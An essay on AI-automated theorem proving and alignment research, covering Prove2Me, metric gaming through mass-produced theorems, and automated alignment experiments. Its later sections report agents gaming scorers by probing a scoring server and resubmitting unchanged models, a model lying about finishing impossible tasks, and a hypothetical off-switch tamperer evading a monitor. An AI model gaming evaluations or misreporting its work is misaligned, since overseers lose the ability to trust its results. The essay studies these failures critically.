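*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why many agents can't work effectively on a large project by filling in the `sorry` gaps in a shared set of files. When one agent changes a lemma, Lean has to recompile everything that depends on it, and agents who edit the same files interfere with one another.

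Prove2Me therefore stores each theorem's statement separately from its proofs:

1. Someone posts a statement, with a description in ordinary language so that others can search for it. Nobody can edit the statement afterwards.
2. An agent posts a "proof-sketch", which proves the statement from other statements, including ones that nobody has proved yet. The proof of `goal` above works in the same way.
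3. Each unproved statement becomes a task of its own. Another agent can work on it without compiling the theorem that needs it.
4. When the last of these statements has a proof, the platform marks the original theorem as proved.

Agents can also post a disproof. A valid proof-sketch may rely on a false lemma, and without a disproof, agents could spend days on a branch that can never be finished. During the Fermat run, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that it was true, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case.

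Checking pieces separately can also miss circular reasoning. If the proof of A relies on B and the proof of B relies on A, each can pass its own check even though neither theorem has been established. After the run, Anthropic recompiled every theorem outside the platform and then built the whole proof as one Lean project, which rules out such circularity.

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes the platform as the only thing that changed between failure and success. The evidence doesn't establish this, since Anthropic hasn't published a controlled comparison. Chen and colleagues are more careful about their own smaller projects, where newer models and the new platform arrived together. Still, the platform addresses the problems Anthropic reported.

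The run used about six billion output tokens. The Next Web calculates that these would cost $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model, excluding the input tokens. In a smaller project, six agents on two consumer subscriptions, priced at $400 in total, took 13 days to formalize material from a textbook on bandit algorithms, which learn by trial and error which choices work best. This material is close to the mathematics some alignment theorists use.

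Working on theorems in isolation made the Fermat proof repetitive. Claude later estimated that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files match one in another file word for word, and that one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The repetition makes the code a poor library to build on, though it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

### What is left for people?

AI can now do much of what volunteers did in the Equational Theories Project, such as turning a known argument into Lean. Buzzard still plans to add basic number theory to Mathlib and to write a document that helps people explore the modern proof. People can't read new Lean code nearly as fast as AI can write it. Mathlib had about 3,000 open proposals for changes in September 2026, and its maintainers did not accept reviews by AI.

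On Prove2Me, the main human role is "captain" of a mission. The captain chooses the goal and the important lemmas, and has to confirm each of their formal statements individually. The captain doesn't need to know Lean, because an AI agent that has seen only the Lean code translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics, which the captain compares with the original paper. Chen and colleagues leave this judgement to the captain rather than to AI, and cite an audit in which only about 43% of the formal statements that AI had proved were faithful.

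A captain in alignment theory would often have no original paper to compare the translation with. The translation could show that a definition of corrigibility leaves out something the captain meant to include, but not that the captain's own idea of corrigibility is wrong.

### Does alignment theory meet the conditions?

Both projects had four advantages:

| Condition | Equational Theories Project | Fermat's Last Theorem |
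|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | Settle 22,028,942 implications | Prove a one-line statement |
| Shared definitions | A few short ones | Mathlib's, plus many that agents took from the literature |
| Separable tasks | Most implications can be tackled alone | Proof-sketches divide the proof into thousands of tasks |
| Automatic acceptance | Kernel, with human review of the code | Kernel, then a check of the whole proof |

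Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture about natural latents had all four of these properties. It was an exact inequality about standard quantities, and Comparator could check any proof of it. After Lorell posted a proof, other contributors soon strengthened the result, making this a small but successful machine-checked collaboration in alignment theory.

Most of alignment theory lacks a fixed target. "Find a way to supervise AI systems more capable than we are" is not a statement anyone can prove, and nobody can say what fraction of the work is done. By contrast, volunteers in the Equational Theories Project could see exactly how many implications were left. They also had questions at every level of difficulty, so an idea that failed on the hardest could still settle thousands of others.

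Without shared definitions, two people may formalize the same idea in incompatible ways, and neither can use the other's lemmas. A project that settled on one definition of corrigibility now would probably choose badly, because theorists are still finding flaws in the candidates. Automated proving makes it easier to start anyway, because if the definition changes, AI agents can try to repair everything that depended on it. When Anthropic's Fermat proof moved to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 files needed individual repairs, so changes on that scale are possible.

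Alignment theory could gain the most from **separable tasks**. Suppose a theorem about debate assumes that the debaters play optimally, while a theorem about learning shows only that training gets them close to optimal play. Readers of two separate papers could easily overlook the gap. In a proof sketch that uses both theorems, the last step won't compile until someone supplies a lemma about debaters who play almost optimally. Researchers could then see exactly what was missing and give it to someone else to prove.

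**Automatic acceptance** is available for proofs and disproofs of agreed statements, but not for the definitions in those statements.

Alignment theorists could get around some of these obstacles by copying the Equational Theories Project. They could collect 20 proposed definitions of corrigibility and state them all in the same small model of an agent with an off switch. Asking whether each definition implies each of the others gives 20 × 19 = 380 questions. The kernel could check every answer, and each counterexample would be a specific policy, such as one that hides the switch, that meets one definition and violates another. The results would show which definitions are equivalent and give theorists concrete policies to argue about where definitions disagree, though they wouldn't determine which definition is right.

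### Question banks and bounties

In late 2024, *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* urged theorists to prepare so that they wouldn't waste "a week or two thinking of what to ask" when a much better AI prover came out. It also called for formal proofs of all theoretical results, because AI models tended to hide flaws in proofs they couldn't finish.

The author then set up a code repository and a planning document for formalizing the missing definitions. The project quickly became too big for one undergraduate, and the winter break ended. The author still thought it "insane" that nobody was running a crash program, and offered to tell anyone interested where the work had stopped. The Lean library for game theory has since filled some of the gaps.

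The Equational Theories Project has since led to a working question bank. A contest described on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, uses a list of about 62,000 laws, which gives nearly four billion possible questions. AI systems must answer each question with a Lean proof or a finite counterexample, and a program accepts or rejects the answer. Software can generate these questions because each pair of laws gives one. In alignment theory, someone would have to think of most questions individually.

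An undergraduate starting today would need much less help with the proofs. Prove2Me had 186 missions by September 2026, and anyone can propose another and invite other people's agents to work on it. Somebody who understands the subject would still need to check the definitions carefully.

The mathematician who proposed bounties for machine-checked proofs on Manifund also suggests a way to test an AI system's claim of mathematical progress. A person asks the system to describe the result in ordinary language, writes the formal statement by hand, and then asks AI to prove that statement.

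Bounties for machine-checked proofs would let a sponsor pay strangers without judging their mathematics, but a carelessly stated theorem would waste the money. For example, if a prize for corrigibility used a faulty model in which nobody can press the shutdown button, any policy would qualify.

As AI makes proofs easier to produce, sponsors may get more for their money by paying people to break definitions. A sponsor could post a definition of corrigibility with a list of formally stated dangers, such as hiding the shutdown button, and pay for any policy that meets the definition but does something on the list. The kernel could check such an entry. If someone found a policy that was dangerous in a way that wasn't on the list, a person would have to decide whether to pay.

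## What happens if progress is measured by the number of theorems proved?

Anyone who funds alignment theory, whether through bounties or a grant the size of Resolution's, needs some way to tell whether the field is making progress. The number of machine-checked theorems is a poor measure because AI systems can now raise it indefinitely without making any AI system safer. It is attractive because software can do the counting and nobody has to judge which results are good, and using it would turn alignment theory into Carlsmith's "number go up" kind of research.

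### How to turn one theorem into 153,600

Suppose an AI agent tampers with its off switch in a fraction *p* of its runs. A monitor gets better at spotting tampering the more often it happens, and a theorist models this by assuming that the monitor catches a fraction *p* of the cases. The agent then gets away with tampering in a fraction *p*(1 − *p*) of its runs, which is never more than 1/4:

```lean
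import Mathlib

theorem missed (p : ℝ) : p * (1 - p) ≤ 1 / 4 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (p - 1 / 2)]
```

The proof uses the fact that (*p* − 1/2)² is never negative. The theorem is true but weak. An agent that gets away with tampering in a quarter of its runs is not safe, and the theorist has given no reason to think that real monitors improve in this way.

An AI system told to prove as many safety theorems as possible could now add these:

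```lean
theorem missed_26 (p : ℝ) : p * (1 - p) ≤ 26 / 100 := by
  linarith [missed p]

theorem missed_trained (p : ℝ) (steps : ℕ) (_h : 1000000 ≤ steps) :
    p * (1 - p) ≤ 1 / 4 :=
  missed p

theorem caught (p : ℝ) : 3 / 4 ≤ 1 - p * (1 - p) := by
  linarith [missed p]
```

- `missed_26` raises the limit from 25% to 26%.
- `missed_trained` is about agents trained for at least a million steps. This makes it look more relevant to real networks, but the proof never uses the number of steps. Lean normally warns about unused assumptions, and the underscore in `_h` turns the warning off.
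- `caught` restates the first theorem. In at least 75% of runs, the agent either leaves the switch alone or gets caught.

The system can use every whole-number limit from 25% to 99%, which makes 75 theorems. Stating each in both ways doubles that to 150. The system can then add any combination of ten irrelevant assumptions, including none, to each theorem. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such combinations, so the total is 150 × 1,024 = 153,600 theorems.

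The kernel would accept all the theorems, and none is vacuous. But suppose a real monitor catches only 10% of tampering, regardless of how often tampering occurs. An agent that tampers in half of its runs would then do so undetected in 45% of them. None of the theorems applies to this agent, because they all rest on the same false assumption. The theorist would learn more from measuring how often a real monitor catches tampering than from the whole collection of theorems.

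A stricter count could leave out theorems that follow from earlier ones in a step or two, but plenty of pointless theorems have long proofs and would still be counted. *Compression is all you need* describes the mathematics people do as a "vanishingly small" part of everything they could validly deduce. A system could keep proving new theorems outside that part forever.

### Why counting used to work

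A theorem count was more informative when proofs took a lot of human work. Suppose a theorist with a good new idea can prove an important theorem in a year, and a theorist without one needs twenty. Someone with three such theorems after five years almost certainly has good ideas. If AI lets both theorists finish in a day, we can infer very little about either of them from three theorems.

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) makes this argument about mathematics as a whole. David Bessis, who left research to found a machine-learning company, thinks that the real product of mathematics is understanding, which nobody can measure, and that theorems were the best objective substitute. People find proofs so hard that they usually had to develop new concepts to make progress, so solving a famous conjecture was a "cryptographic proof" that somebody had found one. Mathematicians therefore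 gave credit and jobs to whoever proved the hardest theorems, which also rewarded the development of new concepts, but AI can now prove theorems without developing those concepts.

David Bessis's own career is an example. Bessis once wrote a paper whose main theorem was easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. Bessis never submitted the paper to a journal, but used one of its definitions in another paper to settle a classical conjecture, and that second paper established Bessis's reputation. Bessis now calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions. Giving proofs more credit than definitions would do even more harm in alignment theory, where good definitions are scarcer than proofs.

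However, AI proofs sometimes contain new ideas, so the proof of a hard theorem is still some evidence of a new idea, though weaker evidence than it used to be.

Counting theorems also discourages people from cleaning up formal proofs so that others can reuse them. When the startup Math Inc used AI to translate the sphere-packing proofs into Lean, volunteers had already spent years on a project to do the same. The startup's code established that the proofs were correct, but other people could not easily build on it. Someone still had to turn it into general, reusable library code, and Bessis points out that there was no longer any reward for doing so.

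In April, Bessis imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, and urged mathematicians to decide in advance what they would say. In *Beyond the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes repeating the warning to mathematicians in Paris on November 18, two days before Alpöge released the 17-million-line proof.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration on September 11, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It calls the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians "severely misaligned". The companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, but the signatories write that for mathematicians, solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution used to be a sure sign of new ideas, and people would then spend years simplifying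 it until it could go into a textbook. The signatories fear that rushed announcements leave no time for this work or for crediting earlier authors, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground".

The Riemann proof fits their complaint, but people began to simplify and explain it within days, so a rushed announcement doesn't always stop that slower work.

### Too many papers to read

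Theoretical computer science, from which alignment theorists borrow much of their mathematics, already has more papers than its reviewers can handle. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, but the public list of submissions shows 1,665, despite a new limit of five per author. Two other theory conferences grew by 50% and 66% in a year.

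These numbers don't show how many of the papers are good. The organizers' concern is that AI lets people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. Reviewers can't properly discuss so many papers, and some speakers may be unable to answer basic questions about their own results. The organizers therefore adopted several rules as experiments:

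- Authors must be human, give their names and make their submissions public.
- At least one author must present the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone, whatever its technical merits.
- Authors and reviewers may both use language models, but STOC requires authors to disclose any substantive use.

Universities have a similar problem with hiring. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes the saying "Deans can't read but they can count" and admits that computer scientists often count papers too. A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works dated July 2026 or later, plus any number of earlier ones. They also want committees to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain a proof at a blackboard.

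In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts points out that many European committees already judge candidates on three papers, so a fourth adds almost nothing to an application. This limit stops candidates from gaining an advantage just by publishing more, but the committee still has to judge the three papers.

Fortnow expects people to game some of the newer signals as well. Once departments judge candidates by their disclosures of AI use, candidates will word those disclosures carefully and perhaps misleadingly.

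### Who decides which theorems matter?

Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, thinks mathematicians should openly choose what to value. When proofs were hard, they could judge results by difficulty. A lemma mattered if it helped with a famous problem, and they rarely had to defend that judgement. Now that difficulty is a poor guide, Braverman says, "moving the goalposts" is part of a mathematician's job. If someone learned to make gold, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating for valuing it less. AI can help people explore the options, but it can't decide what matters to them.

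Judging theorems by how much people in the field value them works well in pure mathematics, where people can legitimately value a theorem for its beauty or for the fun of proving it. It works only partly in alignment theory. People have to decide which harms an AI system must avoid, but whether a theorem makes those harms less likely is a question of fact. Even if theorists all agreed that `missed` was important, it would still imply nothing about a monitor that catches 10% of tampering.

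### The case for more theorems

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) are more enthusiastic about the large number of new results, which they call "extremely exciting" for the growth of knowledge. They list four functions of mathematics, including discovering fundamental truths and providing tools for applications. A true result can serve either of these two functions before people understand its proof.

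Resolution's agents can use Hironaka's theorem without any person reading the 600,000 lines behind it. Even changing a constant can be worthwhile if it strengthens the theorem, as each improvement to Lorell's bound on natural latents did in alignment theory. `missed_26`, by contrast, is weaker than the theorem it came from.

Bessis partly agrees. He accepts that unintelligible proofs may have "significant residual value". He would think it rational to spend $10 billion on computing for the equations of plasma containment if that brought fusion power sooner, even if understanding the results took another century or two. He wouldn't say the same of the Riemann hypothesis, where he thinks understanding is the point.

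Alignment theory resembles fusion in this respect, because people want safe systems more than they want elegant explanations. But engineers can test a reactor by switching it on, and nobody can safely do the same with a superintelligent system. People would have to rely on the theorem's assumptions, so they would need to understand its statement even if they never read the proof.

These are good reasons to keep producing theorems, but not to measure progress by counting them. The value comes from a few results that somebody can use, and having many others makes those few harder to find. Etingof and Gerovitch also want more than a larger number of theorems, and would judge mathematicians less by papers and more by talks, discussion and oral examination.

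### What else could alignment theorists count?

One alternative is to count the assumptions that new theorems remove. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed one by showing that an honest debater doesn't need unlimited computing power. Extending Nayebi's theorem about long tasks to realistic discount factors would be a similar advance. A kernel can help by checking a proof that the new theorem implies the old one.

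A theorist could game this measure by publishing `missed_trained` first and then announcing `missed` as an improvement that no longer requires a million steps of training. A less obvious trick is to move an assumption into a definition, where fewer readers will notice it. Removing an assumption should therefore count only if real systems violate it, and checking this usually takes an experiment.

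Predictions confirmed on trained models are harder to fake, because the theorist doesn't control what the model does. But a theorist could predict only what everyone already expects, or make many predictions and report only the successes. If each of 20 independent predictions has a 5% chance of coming true by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Theorists could prevent this by publishing all their predictions in advance and asking a skeptic to estimate how likely each one is. A success would then count for much more if the skeptic had thought it unlikely. Even then, a theory that predicts today's models well may fail on more capable ones.

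Funders could also reward the number of proposals refuted. A good refutation saves people from spending years on a bad idea, and a kernel can check it if the proposal is precise. But bad proposals are easy to make. An AI system could invent a thousand definitions of corrigibility and refute most of them overnight, so this number is almost as easy to inflate as the number of theorems. A better measure would count only refutations of proposals that somebody seriously intended to use and that have no simple repair. Barnes's discovery of obfuscated arguments would qualify, though it came from experiments and not from a proof.

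Counting the AI designs changed because of a theorem comes closest to measuring what the theory is for. It would count Thornley's theorems about shutdown, which led to a new way of training agents. But a company could game the measure by making a trivial change, or by crediting a theorem for a decision it had already made. A changed design may also be no safer than the old one. The measure is slow too, so logical induction might score nothing for decades even if its ideas later proved essential.

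Confirmed predictions are probably the best of these measures for now, since they can come years before a company changes anything and they test the assumptions that a kernel can't check. A funder could combine them with the hiring proposal's limit by asking each team for its three best results a year. For each result, a team member would explain in person which assumptions real networks violate and what the theory still predicts about those networks. A team with 153,600 theorems about the monitor would then have no advantage over a team with three, and somebody would probably ask how often a real monitor catches tampering.

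## Will alignment theory be automated before alignment experiments?

Measuring how often a real monitor catches tampering requires an experiment, and AI systems are getting good at experiments as well as proofs. In December 2024, *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* predicted that theory would be automated first, during a period before AI became good at long projects.

There are sensible reasons to expect alignment theory to be automated first. A kernel provides a clean training signal, and theorists can check a proof without training a network, which saves time and expensive chips. An AI system rewarded for impressive experimental results may also learn to rig experiments, whereas a kernel rejects a flawed proof however persuasive it seems.

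### A window that barely opened

The forecast's two or three months of preparation would have ended around March 2025. In February 2026, the public models in First Proof solved only two of ten research questions, and AI was not settling open problems in bulk until October. The forecast was right about what AI would learn to do, but about a year and a half too early.

It was less accurate about the order. The systems that proved these theorems were often good at long projects too, as Claude's eleven-day run on Fermat's Last Theorem showed. An agent that can manage a project like that can also write training code, run it and examine the results.

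Resolution's founders thought that coding agents' rapid improvement in late 2025 had made automated experiments feasible. When they launched in mid-2026, they saw AI's progress in research mathematics as more recent, so by their account experiments had a small head start over theory.

### Theory as a filter

Resolution still bets on theory, partly because its founders think theory will let people automate more of the experiments. AI agents can produce far more ideas than people can examine, so people need ways to filter out the bad ones, such as experiments or a theory that explains why a method should work.

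Suppose agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and experiments pass 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. People then have to examine 9 good ideas and 99 bad ones. Adding a theoretical check that is equally accurate, with errors independent of the experiments' errors, would leave about 8 good ideas and 10 bad ones. People would have to examine 18 ideas instead of 108, and nearly half would be good.

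The benefit of using both theory and experiment as filters depends on the two failing in different ways. If the theorist and the experimenter both use a definition of manipulation that leaves out selective truth-telling, a system that misleads people with carefully chosen facts will pass both checks. Theory is a better filter when it is developed independently than when agents write it to justify an experiment they have already run.

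### Agents that do alignment experiments

Two studies from 2026 gave AI agents nearly the whole experimental cycle, from proposing an idea to testing it.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, studies a small version of a central alignment problem, which is how people could train a system more capable than themselves. A weak language model stands in for the people and a stronger one for the system. In the main task, the models judge which of two chatbot replies is better. The strong model has to learn from training examples that the weak model has labeled, sometimes wrongly.

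The score is the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers:

(strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a strong model that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing code and findings. Within five days they reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

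The agents' methods did not always work in other settings. The researchers tried two of them on other tasks. One succeeded at judging both mathematics and code, but the other failed on code. The researchers also tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a percentage point, which could have been chance.

The agents also found ways to cheat. They could submit predictions to a scoring server an unlimited number of times, so they changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose. This revealed the correct answers to the examples they were least sure about. On the coding task, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which bypassed both models. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks.

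Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, took on ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, power seeking and flattery. Their procedure, published in August, has more safeguards:

1. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 survey the literature.
2. Five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results, so it can't invent a justification afterwards.
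3. A monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy a stronger model's behavior.
4. The agent trains a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scores it on three to five safety benchmarks.
5. The researchers test the leading methods on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

On each benchmark, the program measures what fraction of the gap to a perfect score the training has closed. It combines the *n* fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore scores zero if it leaves any one kind of deception untouched.

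The agents' top method outperformed the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in adversarial scenarios.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method did better than these ideas on all seven failures the ideas addressed, after an average of about six hours. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

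This comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted one idea and could not revise it, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it was. The tests on unseen data are stronger evidence that the methods work.

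The studies found different effects from human guidance. Wen and colleagues' agents did much better when each started from a different broad direction, because otherwise they converged on a few approaches. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from starting agents with a researcher's specific idea. The two results are compatible, since a broad direction leaves an agent free to change course. Wen and colleagues also found that specific ideas generated in advance worked badly.

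In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. A score of 65% is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, though Sonnet 5 targeted only those ten failures and Anthropic's training has to cover many more.

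In both studies, people had already decided what counted as success. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. This resembles the theorists' trouble with definitions, since a bad benchmark can mislead an automated experimenter just as a bad definition can mislead an automated prover.

### How much research does AI already do?

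AI companies have automated much of their own work, and most of it is closer to experiments than to theorems. Anthropic's October securities filing put the share of its code written by Claude above 90% for September, compared with 80% in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Writing code is only part of research. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and Claude models researched and rated how far each kind of task was automated. The estimated share for February was below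 1%. No part of the measured work was fully autonomous in August.

The company made this estimate of its own progress, using its own models as judges. The estimate also covers AI development in general, so it doesn't show how much alignment research Claude leads.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic from outside and estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up.

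Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

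Proving a stated theorem and raising a benchmark score are both well-specified tasks, so METR's finding doesn't indicate whether theory or experiments will be automated first. It does suggest that AI will speed up the well-specified parts of both fields before the rest.

### Mistakes that people don't notice

Bowkis and colleagues think automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people judge whether the next generation is safe. People and agents combine their research into an overall estimate of the probability that the new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is low enough, people deploy the model and it joins the research.

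Reaching this estimate takes judgement, and people's judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. Agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make whatever mistakes reviewers miss. They may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, use arguments that people can't follow, and produce more work than anyone can review properly.

Scientists have often held wrong theories for a long time. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an aether until experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers might discover a mistake like this in their own theory only after deploying a dangerous model.

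Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of secretly pursuing its own goals, and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is still a 20% chance that it is false, in which case the papers tell us nothing. The probability is then about

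0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10.

That is 10%, a hundred times the first estimate. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions in this way.

Bowkis and colleagues count proving a mathematical result as a "crisp" task, meaning that people can tell whether someone has succeeded. Machine checking catches invalid arguments, but it doesn't test the assumptions that proofs share. If ten valid theorems use the same faulty model of an off switch, that fault keeps all of them from applying to a real switch.

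Writing an experiment's code is also crisp, but designing the experiment involves many small judgements. Someone who automates the search for bad behavior has to decide which behavior to look for, what situations to put the model in and how to interpret the transcripts. Agents can also misreport crisp work. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29% of samples on impossible coding tasks. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of their agents' attempts. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Resubmitting an invalid proof to a kernel doesn't help, because the kernel returns the same result each time.

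Bowkis and colleagues discuss two remedies, both similar to Carlsmith's:

- **Generalization:** train agents on tasks that people can check, and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the agent learns the wrong thing.
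- **Scalable oversight:** split a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance through debate. Some of the pieces will still need judgement, and existing methods have no good way to put uncertain pieces back together when they share assumptions.

Theorists could help fill gaps in both remedies. A theory of learning might predict when a skill will carry over, and a better debate protocol might handle shared assumptions. Resolution, which two of the four researchers helped found, works on both problems. People may therefore need some new theory before they can trust automated experiments, even though these are already running.

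### Comparing the two step by step

The table compares the evidence as of December 2026. Its steps are broader than the seven steps of theoretical research so that they also cover experiments.

| Step | Formal theory | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Question | People stated nearly all the problems AI has solved, and alignment has few exact ones | People chose the failures and benchmarks in both automated studies |
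| Method | AI finds new proof strategies, but people still supply most definitions | Agents find effective training methods, mostly by adapting known ones |
| Execution | AI writes long proofs with little help | Agents write the code and run hundreds of experiments |
| Check | A kernel settles whether a proof is valid, and people check the statement | Unseen tests and monitors catch many errors, but agents find loopholes |
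| Interpretation | People judge whether real networks fit the assumptions | People judge whether better scores mean safer behavior in use |

AI is strong at execution in both fields, but theoretical results are clearly easier to check. Experimental questions are easier to choose, because alignment researchers have many public benchmarks and few precise conjectures. Agents could start experiments on flattery or deception before anyone defines those concepts in Lean.

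The method row is harder to judge. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on flattery, 98% of the methods they proposed trained a model on its own better answers, an approach based on earlier research. *AutoRL* (2026) reports that agents supervising reinforcement learning are good at adjusting and repairing an existing training recipe. Developing fundamentally different learning methods remains harder. AI provers have arguably been more inventive, as with the chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof, but they had an exact goal.

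AI is also improving at some smaller decisions within a project. The Next Web describes an Anthropic test in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is easier than choosing the project, but both require the same kind of judgement.

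So AI has automated proofs but not the rest of theory, which limits how much it can speed up theorists. Suppose a theorist spends a third of the week on proofs and the rest on questions, definitions and interpretation. If AI made the proofs instant and changed nothing else, the theorist would work only 1.5 times as fast. An experimenter who spends 80% of the week writing code and running tests would work five times as fast if agents took over all of it.

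Real theorists could gain more than this, because proofs that are easy to produce also help them test definitions. AI may also get better at the conceptual steps directly, and evaluators have begun to measure this ability. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 partly on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Carlsmith worries that people may not be able to rate such arguments well enough to train AI on them.

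On present evidence, automated experiments have done more for alignment than automated proofs have. Agents have developed training methods that measurably reduce known kinds of misbehavior. The best new theorem with an AI-written proof concerns natural latents. It is much more certain than the experimental results, but it is further from use and has not yet changed how anyone trains a model.

### The argument after the Riemann proof

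When Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, some people thought it was bad news for AI safety. They expected an AI system capable of such leaps in mathematics to soon make them in AI research too, and thought current alignment methods would probably fail on the systems that resulted. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that powerful AI is coming soon but draws a more hopeful conclusion.

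Snider's main point is that AI became superhuman at research before it became broadly autonomous in the real world. AI companies were working on both, so this order was luck, but it may give people time to have AI do safety research before AI systems are too dangerous to trust with it. Claude also kept working on an enormously hard problem, and Snider suspects that Alpöge would not have noticed anything wrong if Claude had called it too hard. A system that can work through 175,000 Lean files might also be able to work through the billions of features inside a neural network.

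One commenter asked how research differs from real-world autonomy, apart from not needing a robot. The question is fair, because an agent that works unsupervised on a computer for weeks already has a good deal of autonomy. Snider also expects that security measures would have stopped Claude if it had tried to break into a university's computers to look for a proof. That is reassuring about the security, but it doesn't show that Claude wouldn't try.

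The Riemann proof is also unusual in that nobody had to trust Claude, because Lean checked the proof. If Claude reported that one feature in a network represents honesty and another deception, people could not check the report with a proof checker like Lean.

The opposing worry is that the same abilities will speed up AI development more than alignment research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had set out part of the reasoning two weeks before the Riemann proof. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. The argument goes from METR's finding to an estimate of how much AI is speeding up individual researchers:

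1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while computing power still adds one, algorithms must now add three. On various assumptions, algorithmic progress is two to three times as fast as before.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the first increases, the work has to grow by the square of the speed-up, so by 4 to 9 times.
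3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so sustaining the new pace takes even more. Cotra's rough estimate is 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12 times. Cotra stresses how uncertain the estimate is. Step 2 also relies on the assumption that work and computing power matter equally, which is a convenient simplification.

If AI doubled the speed of both alignment research and AI development, researchers would make the same amount of alignment progress for each new generation of models, but in half the time. For Snider's hope to be met, alignment research would have to speed up more than AI development. AI developers can usually measure what they want, so their agents get quick and clear feedback. Chen and colleagues expect that some alignment failures will appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment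 slow. They worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability as a result.

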